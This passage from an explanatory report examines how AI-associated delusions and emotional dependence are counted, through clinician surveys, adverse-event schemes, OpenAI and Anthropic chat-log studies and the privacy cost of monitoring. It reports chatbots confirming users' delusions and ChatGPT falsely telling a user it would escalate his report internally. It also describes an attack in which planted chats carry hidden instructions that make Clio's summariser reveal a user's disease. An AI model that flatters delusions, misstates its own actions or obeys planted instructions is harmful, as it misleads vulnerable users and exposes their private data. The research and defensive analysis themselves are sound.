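| 20 | 0.8% of patients | 2.2% of patients |
| 50 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Some psychologists specialise in psychosis or in young people who use chatbots heavily, and they may have several cases each. If 15 out of 100 psychologists had five cases each and the rest had none, 75 of the group's 5,000 patients would be affected, or 1.5%. That is five times the formula's estimate, even though the same 15% of psychologists would say yes.

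The low response rate adds more uncertainty. The association drew a random sample, which is better than asking for volunteers, but only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey. More than 19,700 were invited, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Psychologists who had seen a worrying case may have been more willing to reply. At most 186 respondents reported cases of distorted thinking or delusions, which would be under 1% of everyone invited if no non-respondents had seen a case. The true share is probably higher, but the survey can't show by how much.

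Worries about chatbots are also far more common than cases of harm. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. Almost all the psychologists (97%) said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs. Neither figure shows how many of them had a patient who came to harm.

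For a January 2026 New York Times article, *How bad are A.I. delusions?*, Valentino-DeVries and Hill interviewed more than 100 clinicians. Such interviews can bring out detail that a questionnaire misses, but researchers cannot calculate a rate from the number of clinicians who remember a case unless they know how many patients those clinicians treated and how many others declined to talk. Two clinicians may also be describing the same patient, since someone hospitalized with psychosis may have a psychiatrist, a therapist and a family doctor.

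### Reporting chatbots like side effects

In the UK, doctors, pharmacists and patients can already report a harmful reaction to a medicine by sending a Yellow Card to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They need only suspect that the medicine caused the reaction. The regulator looks for patterns across many reports, so a doctor who has seen one strange case can help identify a harm that no single clinic could have found.

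Doctors don't report most side effects. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, each report represents about 17 cases. But the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, or about six to 50 cases per report. Regulators therefore use reporting schemes mainly to detect new problems, and rely on other studies to find out how common they are.

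General chatbots mostly fall outside the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme covers medicines and medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends on the purpose for which the company offers it. An app sold as a treatment for depression could qualify. ChatGPT is offered as a general assistant, so a doctor whose patient became delusional while using it would usually have no regulator to report the case to.

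Frances and his co-author wrote in Psychiatric Times in October 2025 that they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. They want companies to monitor chatbots as drug makers monitor medicines. Clinicians cannot see other users' chats, but a channel for their reports would complement company monitoring by including diagnoses, which companies cannot see. With such a channel, the Vanderbilt clinicians who noticed more patients with AI-related delusions could have found out quickly whether other hospitals had noticed the same.

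A useful report would need the name and version of the chatbot, the dates when heavy use and symptoms began, and ideally part of the chat log. In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the psychiatrists could see from excerpts of a patient's conversations how the chatbot had appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drug use was also a cause, according to the paper's title, and a form with a box only for the chatbot would leave it out.

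Doctors often check whether a medicine is causing symptoms by stopping it and seeing whether the symptoms go away. This is harder with a chatbot, because a patient admitted to hospital may lose access to their phone, start antipsychotic medication and begin sleeping properly in the same week. Recovery would then be poor evidence that the chatbot had caused the symptoms.

### Asking every patient

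None of these methods works well if clinicians don't know that a patient uses a chatbot. Østergaard wants health professionals to discuss chatbot use with their patients, and Sheffield suggests that psychiatrists regularly check how much patients use AI and whether it is isolating them. Shen and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT's replies to psychotic messages, also recommend routine questions, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*.

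In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked first-time visitors to a psychotherapy outpatient unit at a German university hospital whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 patients who answered the questionnaire between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1%) said yes.

In the Danish records, only 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any reason. The German share is about 130 times as high. The German patients came later, when more people used chatbots, and they were seeking psychotherapy, which may make them more willing to discuss their problems with a chatbot. Those differences could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. The Danish patients' notes probably leave out most of their chatbot use.

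It would be wrong to multiply the 38 Danish cases by 130 as well, which would give about 4,900 patients, or 9% of the total. Clinicians are more likely to write down chatbot use when it seems to be doing damage, so the notes probably contain a larger share of the harmful use than of the harmless use. The amount of unrecorded harm is unknown, because the German survey shows only how much use goes unrecorded.

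Of the 197 users who answered its question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful. An unhelpful reply isn't necessarily harmful, but a clinician would want to know that a patient had turned to a chatbot in a crisis and not been helped. Young Americans who had sought mental health advice from chatbots were far more positive in the survey by McBain and colleagues, but that survey asked about advice in general.

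Some patients don't answer even when asked. Diel and colleagues excluded 236 of their 1,048 patients for skipping the main question, which was whether they had used a chatbot for their mental health. If none of the 236 had, the true share among all 1,048 would be 23%, and if all of them had, it would be 46%. A statistical model predicted 29.5% for the excluded group, but it used only age, sex and diagnosis, so it could not detect people who skipped the question out of embarrassment.

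A yes or no answer about chatbot use also leaves out how the patient uses it, which matters most. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that in some reported cases, patients conceal what they wrote to the chatbot rather than the fact that they use one. Diel and colleagues suggest asking whether patients use chatbots in a crisis, in ways that reinforce symptoms, or in place of human support. The last of these comes close to emotional dependence, which neither search of patient records was designed to find. A patient who lacks insight and would deny that anything was wrong could still say how many hours they spend with a chatbot and whom they have stopped seeing.

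Routine questions would also make research on first episodes more reliable, provided that clinicians asked every patient in the same way. Researchers could then compare heavy chatbot use among first-episode patients, established patients and people with other conditions without worrying that doctors had questioned one group more closely. Recorded cases would jump when a hospital introduced the question, so the hospital would need to note the date. Otherwise someone searching the records later could mistake better questioning for a rise in psychosis.

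## Prevalence estimates from company chat logs

A chatbot company can search the conversations of all its users, including people who would never see a psychiatrist or answer a survey. Users who don't recognize their delusions may still describe them to the chatbot at length. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. OpenAI published prevalence estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a study of 1.5 million conversations in January 2026.

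### What OpenAI estimated

OpenAI estimated the share of weekly active users who showed possible signs of three problems, and the share of all messages that contained such signs.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

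Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That gives 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Adding the three numbers would count some users more than once, because some show more than one kind of sign.

OpenAI identifies these signs using written guides it calls taxonomies. The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and less severe signals such as isolated delusions. But the 0.07% figure covers only emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and OpenAI does not say whether isolated delusions count. A user who wrongly believes they have made a mathematical breakthrough but is otherwise well might be left out. The figure also includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT. It therefore does not measure how common AI-associated delusions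 are.

The guide to emotional reliance describes something close to emotional dependence, but the published 0.15% figure is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which could be a much looser standard.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. Detecting psychosis in a user is a different task, and OpenAI gives no agreement figure for it. The percentages include agreement by chance. If the clinicians rated half of the responses as desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.42 to 0.54.

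Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) described live measurements of how often new models responded badly in sensitive conversations. These measurements had "wide error bars" and did not count affected users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new estimate of how many users show signs of distress. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, which covers voice models, also scores responses. Better responses may well help people, but they are not evidence that fewer people have delusions, because the 0.07% could stay the same even if ChatGPT answered every deluded user perfectly.

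### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

The same few people can produce very different rates, depending on whether a company counts users, conversations or messages. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 users who each have ten conversations of ten messages in a week. Seven of them show signs of a delusion, each in five conversations and in four messages of each of those conversations.

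| What the company counts | Total | With signs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.014% |
| Conversations | 100,000 | 35 | 0.035% |
| Users in one week | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
| Users in a year, if the same seven show signs every week | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
| Users in a year, if seven different people show signs each week | 10,000 | 364 | 3.6% |

OpenAI's weekly figure could fit either of the last two rows. Episodes of psychosis and mania often last for weeks, so the yearly share is probably well below 3.6%. Only a company that follows the same users over time could calculate the actual share.

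A rate per conversation can also be higher than a rate per user, because people in a delusional spiral may chat far more than others. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each. If each of the seven users in the table had 50 conversations in a week and showed signs in all of them, the rate per conversation would be about 0.35%, five times the rate per user.

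Conversations also vary widely in length. Among those 19 people, the median length was 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a few conversations must have been very long. A rate per conversation gives a quick question the same weight as an exchange that lasts for weeks.

OpenAI's two columns, the share of users and the share of messages, give a rough estimate of how many of an affected person's messages show signs. If people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages contains a sign (0.01% divided by 0.07%). If they send five times as many, about one in 35 does. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the share of users covers only explicit signs while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

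### How false alarms distort a rare rate

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the results. To catch a useful share of cases, it has to accept some false alarms. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

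A classifier's recall is the share of real cases it flags, its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. OpenAI has not published any of these accuracy measures for its estimates, so the next example uses invented figures.

Suppose a classifier checks a million users, 250 of whom have signs of psychosis or mania. With a recall of 80%, it flags 200 of them. With a specificity of 99.95%, it also flags about 500 of the other 999,750. The total is about 700 flagged users, or 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure. But the true rate is 0.025%, and only 29% of the flagged users have these signs.

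In general, the observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The formula for randomised response is a special case of this one, in which recall and specificity both equal p. Researchers using randomised response know p because they chose the cards, but a company has to measure its classifier's recall and specificity.

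The next table applies the formula to an observed rate of 0.07%, with an invented recall of 80%.

| Specificity (invented) | True rate | People among 800 million users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.99% to 99.93% would reduce the estimate from 600,000 people to none. At 99.9%, false alarms would exceed OpenAI's entire count, and the formula would give a negative rate. Errors in recall affect the estimate less. With a specificity of 99.99%, halving recall from 80% to 40% would double the estimated rate to 0.15%.

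All this assumes that 0.07% is the raw share of users a classifier flagged. OpenAI may have had people check the flagged conversations, or corrected the figure in some other way, but it does not say so.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an academic study, gives some idea of how accurate a classifier can be. It used a language model to judge whether individual messages endorsed a delusion. Measured against the most common judgment of three human raters, the model's recall was 80% for users' messages and its precision was 67%. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.53), so some of the model's apparent errors may be messages that people would also disagree about.

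That precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic. If a fifth of the test messages endorsed a delusion, the classifier's specificity was about 90%. At that specificity, if only 100 of a million ordinary messages endorsed a delusion, the classifier would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag nearly 100,000 others. Even if a classifier works on the logs of deluded users, a company therefore can't use it to count delusions among everyone else.

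### What OpenAI would need to publish

For others to check its estimates, OpenAI would need to publish its full definitions, the number of users it sampled, and its rule for deciding when a user with flagged messages counts as a flagged user. It would also need to report precision and recall, with margins of error, and say whether it had already corrected the published rates.

Precision is fairly easy to measure. Clinicians could read the conversations of a few hundred flagged users, chosen at random, and count how many were real cases. The company could then use a simpler version of the formula:

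true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

In the invented example, this gives 0.07% × 29% / 80%, or 0.025% again, without anyone having to measure specificity directly.

Recall is much harder to measure because reviewers have to find the cases the classifier missed. In the example, 50 of the 999,300 unflagged users are missed cases, so reviewers who picked users at random would have to check about 20,000 to find one. They could check fewer by sampling more heavily from users who scored just below the threshold for a flag, provided they corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling.

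OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. When it changes its method, it could run the old and new versions on the same week's conversations and publish both results. Otherwise, if the 0.07% estimate fell to 0.04%, nobody outside the company could tell whether fewer users were ill or the definition had become stricter.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

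*Who's in Charge?* covers almost 1.5 million Claude conversations, chosen at random from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment" using Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets language models classify and summarise conversations without staff reading them. They define disempowerment as a person having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

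The first of these, which the study calls reality distortion, comes closest to an AI-associated delusion. A conversation has reality distortion *potential* if it could lead the user to a false belief. The potential is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes information up, so severe cases also include made-up information unrelated to delusions. *Actual* distortion requires some sign that the user adopted the belief, such as acting on it.

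| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actual action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

In one group of about 50 conversations with actual reality distortion, users had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a conscious AI. Some seemed to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a survey asking whether a chatbot had harmed them would probably have missed them. The action distortion cases, by contrast, included people who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

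The researchers looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so many of the 720 conversations with actual distortion may not be among the 1,140 with severe potential. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% therefore doesn't show that 63% of the severe cases led to actual distortion.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Anthropic's figure is the share of conversations in which Claude said something that could mislead, while OpenAI's is the share of users who seemed unwell.

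The study describes 3,850 conversations showing moderate or severe emotional dependence on Claude. If the sample contained no others, the rate was about 0.26%. In roughly a quarter of these conversations, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Most of the other users had some support, and Claude was filling the gaps in it.

The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Suppose a million conversations include 760 severe cases, a rate of 0.076%. If programmers then add 400,000 harmless conversations, the rate falls to 0.054%, although just as many people are at risk. For the same reason, Claude's rates can't simply be applied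 to ChatGPT or a companion app.

### How the researchers checked the classifiers

A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

To test the larger model, one person rated 50 English conversations on the same scales, producing 350 ratings. The model matched 74% of these ratings and came within one level of 96%. The second figure can include errors that matter, because wrongly rating a moderate conversation as severe inflates the severe rate.

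Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure rare false alarms. A classifier that wrongly called none of 50 harmless conversations severe could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The real rate must be far lower, because the classifier flagged only 0.076% of conversations and false alarms can't outnumber flags. But either a few or most of those flags could be false alarms.

The researchers tested the small model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It discarded about 12% of those that the larger model classified as moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it discarded the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion potential, the 0.076% estimate should rise only to about 0.086%.

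The weakest check was on actual distortion, where the researchers adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes across the larger dataset. However, a false-alarm rate of 0.03% would produce only three mistakes in 10,000 conversations and still account for more than half of the estimated 0.048%. The study's confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% covers only sampling error, not these mistakes.

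The researchers consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because people may regret something later without telling Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the true rate could still be lower than 0.048% if false alarms outnumber missed cases. They also warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

### Users approve of conversations that may harm them

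Claude users can give a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers tested whether a company could find harmful conversations by looking at those that users disliked, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with *actual* reality distortion also received a larger share than average, while those with actual action distortion received a much smaller one, probably because the classifier looked for expressions of regret.

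User ratings therefore can't be used to measure harm. They might help a company find people who regret sending a message, but they would make conversations that fed a delusion look better than ordinary ones, because someone who thinks Claude has confirmed a great discovery has good reason to be pleased.

The finding has limits. People choose which conversations to rate, and those who dislike being flattered may leave without giving a rating. A rating also applies to the whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

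The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. They could not tell whether the risk had grown or different people had begun to leave ratings. For example, complaints about basic mistakes may have become rarer as Claude made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample.

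### What the logs leave out

Companies learn about a user's life outside the chat only if the user mentions it. A man who spends every evening discussing history with ChatGPT and no longer sees his friends may never write a message that looks like dependence. A woman who tells ChatGPT she loves it may have a full social life. A classifier would be more likely to flag her, although he better fits the definition of emotional dependence.

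Harm that builds up over months is also easy to miss. Anthropic's researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone returned every day for reassurance or acted on advice from an earlier chat. OpenAI has worked on using signals spread across many messages to recognise risk that "only becomes clear over time". That work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional dependence.

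Companies can count accounts more easily than people. A person with two ChatGPT accounts may appear twice in OpenAI's figures, and a person who uses both ChatGPT and Claude may be counted twice when the two companies' totals are added together. But if signs of harm are spread across a person's chats on several services, each company may see too little to flag anything.

People who stop using a chatbot are not included in the next week's count. If 100 users with delusions go to hospital and lose access to their phones, the company's rate may fall because those users became more ill. The rate would also fall if an updated model challenged people's delusions and they moved to a competitor's more agreeable chatbot.

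### Whether to rely on company data

The strongest reason to use company data is that it includes people who stay silent for any of the usual reasons. Logs also contain complaints that never reached anyone. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. When Brooks realised he had been deluded, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI had to know, and it falsely replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". OpenAI could search for messages like his and count the people who tried to report harm by telling ChatGPT.

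Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, also found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that the tools can detect at least one severe case, but not how often they would flag a healthy user's chats.

Companies can also measure changes in prevalence more reliably than prevalence itself. If a classifier's recall and specificity stay the same, false alarms largely cancel out when the company compares two periods. With a recall of 80%, a rise in the observed rate from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean a true increase of nearly 0.04 percentage points, whether the original true rate was 0.075% or 0.025%. The comparison fails if users' behaviour changes in ways that alter the classifier's error rates, for example if more users start role-playing as prophets.

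Companies can run experiments at a scale nobody else can. OpenAI already tests new models by giving different versions to different users at the same time. If it assigned the versions at random and followed those users for several months, it could see whether one model led to more signs of delusion or dependence than another. The tests described in OpenAI's November 2025 report compared only the models' responses. Most of the differences were uncertain because the tests were small, but one version of GPT-5.1 did clearly better than its predecessor on emotional reliance.

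The argument against relying on company data is that the company decides what to count and outsiders cannot check the result. Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique of OpenAI's estimates by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies. They object that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail, commit to regular updates, or explain why it chose its categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They want independent audits and published statistics on complaints.

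Companies also decide whether to publish their estimates. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites Adler's warning that AI companies tend to release findings that make them look good. OpenAI's estimates don't clearly fit this pattern, since they led to reports of more than a million users at risk each week, but outsiders can't tell whether the company is withholding less flattering figures.

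Anthropic has been more open about its method and published the full instructions for its classifiers, so other researchers can challenge the definitions or apply them to donated logs. They still can't repeat the study on Claude's users, because only Anthropic has those conversations. An independent auditor could check a random sample of the conversations that each company's classifier flagged, but would have to read some very private messages.

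## The privacy cost of searching conversations for harm

A company that searches conversations for signs of delusion or dependence can use the results to count cases, to have the chatbot answer differently, or to identify the user and alert someone who might help. One classifier could serve all three purposes, but each intrudes more on the user's privacy than the one before.

| Use | What other people learn | What a false alarm does |
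|---|---|---|
| Counting cases | A total for all users | Inflates the total, which the company can correct |
| Changing the reply | Nothing | Gives a healthy user a helpline number or a needlessly sceptical answer |
| Alerting someone | That a particular person may be in danger | Lets a stranger read private messages, and may bring in a relative or the police |

A company that only counts cases can delete each label as soon as it has added it to the total. If it uses labels to change the chatbot's replies, it has to keep each one until the conversation ends, or longer if the next day's replies should take into account that the user was suicidal. Sending an alert also requires a name or contact details, and usually a human reader.

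### How Clio counts conversations

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations relied on its tool Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts features, such as the topic or what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. The system converts these descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar conversations.
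3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again omitting identifying details.
5. Another model audits the summaries and removes any that could still identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

In a test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw chats contained private information. After the first step, 1.5% of the descriptions did, and none of the final summaries did. The model that made these judgments correctly classified about 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. But 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 summaries at 100 conversations per group, the size that Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs. A true leak rate of up to 6% could produce no leaks in 50 summaries.

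Clio also sorted 19,476 artificial chats into 20 known topics with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84% for chats on worrying subjects, such as conspiracy theories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The accuracy tests covered only topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they do not validate judgments about a user's emotional state, which a study of dependence would need.

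### How an outsider could extract a secret

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with Claude. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, one fewer than the minimum group size. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the group is just large enough for Clio to keep, and instructions hidden in the planted chats make the summarising model name the disease. The attack recovered the disease from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats, and the answers it extracted were almost always right.

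Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because each study uses a random sample and the company publishes the dates only afterwards. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and the minimum group size is 50. The attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations, and a target with only one conversation would probably not be in the sample. But a target with 250 conversations, as people in a delusional spiral often have, would have about a 22% chance of appearing at least once.

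Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from Clio's published summaries and failed. They worked from finished summaries, so they did not test whether planting chats could help identify users.

*Urania* (2025) presents an alternative that publishes summaries built only from keywords that several conversations share. It provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can affect the output. In its simplest form, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, then for any output S:

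P(S from D) ≤ e^ε × P(S from D′)

The smaller ε is, the less an outsider can learn about whether a conversation was in the data. With ε = 0.1, one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 1.1. But *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that Urania's guarantee covers individual conversations rather than users. For someone with k conversations, the maximum factor grows to e^(kε). At 250 conversations it is about 70 billion, so the guarantee gives the heaviest users almost no protection.

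### What the protections hide

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations and a user adopts a false belief in 0.048% of them, the rate Anthropic estimated, which gives 120 conversations. If 45 are about a conscious AI, 40 about secret surveillance and 35 about a great discovery, all three groups fall below a minimum size of 50, so Clio would drop them or merge them with other topics. It would do the same to a larger group that came from only two or three accounts.

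A fixed yes-or-no question, such as "does the user seem to hold a delusion?", would avoid some of this loss because Clio would report all 120 as one total. Clio is therefore better at counting a harm researchers have already defined than at discovering a rare one. Anthropic also advises researchers not to use the sizes of Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. The summarising model tends to "assume the worst" and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

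Researchers can't use Clio to follow one person over time, because each study draws a new sample. Anthropic relies on this to argue that outsiders can't combine several studies to identify someone, and says it would have to reconsider that argument if it allowed long-term research. Emotional dependence develops over months, so this privacy protection also keeps researchers from seeing it develop.

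These limits depend partly on company policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Users therefore have to trust the company's policy as well as the method.

### When a company steps in

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company's systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may tell the police. As of August 2025, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In those cases, ChatGPT suggests a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK.

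OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them receive safety notices about their teenager's use of ChatGPT. Adults can now nominate another adult as a "trusted contact", who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds that the user may be discussing self-harm "in a way that indicates a serious safety concern", in OpenAI's words, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the case. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour, and the message to the contact includes no transcript.

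Anthropic also has staff who read flagged conversations and can close accounts, but it does not act automatically on Clio's results alone. The cases Tamkin and colleagues describe involve spam, sexually explicit role-play and the resale of access to Claude, so they don't show how the company handles a user in distress.

The police referrals and trusted contacts cover violence and self-harm, but not delusions or emotional dependence. If a man believes he has made a world-changing discovery and threatens nobody, ChatGPT would at most change its reply to him. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and plans to drive around the clock. OpenAI said ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, and promised an update that would recommend rest.

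OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million weekly users, that would be 630,000 cases a week. Extending human review to these users would take more than 2,600 full-time reviewers, at ten minutes a case.

OpenAI has not announced how many alerts it has sent, what share were mistaken or what happened to the users afterwards, so there is no way to tell whether the alerts work.

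### Stored conversations in court

A court can order a company to disclose conversations it promised to keep private. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. People who had confided in ChatGPT could not opt out, even though the case had nothing to do with mental health.

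Searching conversations for harm could make court orders to disclose chats more damaging. A lawyer in a custody dispute would struggle to read five years of someone's chats, but could immediately find a stored label such as "possible psychosis". A company that only counts cases can avoid this risk by deleting the labels after counting. A company that sends alerts will probably want to keep records of whom it warned and why.

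People who sue over a harm also expose their own conversations. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that the mental health cases against it, which a California court has combined into one proceeding, "inherently involve certain types of private information". Someone too ashamed to tell a friend about a chatbot relationship is unlikely to want lawyers to read the conversations.

### Would monitoring silence the people it seeks?

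Some users might stop confessing things to a chatbot if they knew that their parents or the police might be told. To test this, researchers would have to compare what similar people tell a chatbot with and without a warning about alerts, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. The available studies show how people manage their privacy, but not what happens to at-risk users when a company announces an alert system.

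Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps in early 2025. Many trusted the companion but were wary of the company behind it. They withheld photos, surnames or identity numbers, and four used fake names, but most were willing to discuss feelings, health or family. One thought text was safe because it could not "really be traced back to me". Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much.

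These habits would hardly affect a count, since a classifier can detect despair without knowing the user's surname, but they could make it harder to deliver an alert. The most guarded users are probably missing from this sample, because all 15 participants had agreed to discuss their use with a researcher.

LGBTQ+ people can have more to lose from being exposed. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026, 60 of them LGBTQ+. Some had confided in a chatbot because they were not yet out to anyone. Others kept their identity from it, including a man who feared that the government was tracking transgender people and said "i try not to leave a record". Hobbs and colleagues point out that the people who most value a chatbot as a refuge may also suffer most if someone exposes them. A notice to parents could expose a teenager who isn't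 out. Notifying a trusted contact is safer because the user chooses the person.

LGBTQ+ respondents were also less likely than others to have used a chatbot in the 15 situations the survey described, by an average of 8.5 percentage points (95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely). This gap is weak evidence that fear of monitoring keeps people from using chatbots, because only 13 respondents were not LGBTQ+ and privacy was one of several concerns, along with flattery and the effect of AI on their thinking.

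Some users say they would leave. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts about privacy. One user compared stored memories to "having surveillance in my home", and another reported deleting an account after a new policy allowed the company to train on chats. A third, who claimed to be "very addicted", threatened to leave if the app asked for ID. Researchers studying dependence would want to include that person. But Azam and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned privacy, so their sample can't show how common these reactions are among users. The ID complaint was also about age checks, not searches for distress.

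If knowing that a company scans chats affects users, the effect probably differs between harms, though this and the examples that follow are conjecture. People who are ashamed of suicidal thoughts or dependence have a reason to hide them. Someone with the delusion that they have made a great discovery has no such reason and may want the company to know. A person who already fears surveillance might become more frightened on learning that the company really does scan chats.

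The company could not tell from its own figures whether fear of alerts stops users from telling the chatbot they are suicidal. Suppose 1,000 users are suicidal, 600 of them tell the chatbot, and a classifier detects 80% of those, or 480. If fear of alerts halves the number who tell the chatbot, the classifier will detect 240. The company could then report that cases had fallen by half, although just as many users were suicidal and 300 of them no longer saw a reply pointing them to help.

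### When the label is wrong

*The Dynamics of Delusion* defines endorsing a delusion as apparent belief in something impossible or "highly implausible relative to shared reality". The definition excludes jokes, fiction, figures of speech and hypothetical ideas. Those exclusions are hard to apply because the classifier is given only a message and the three before it. If a user began playing a prophet 20 messages earlier, a message written in that role may look sincere.

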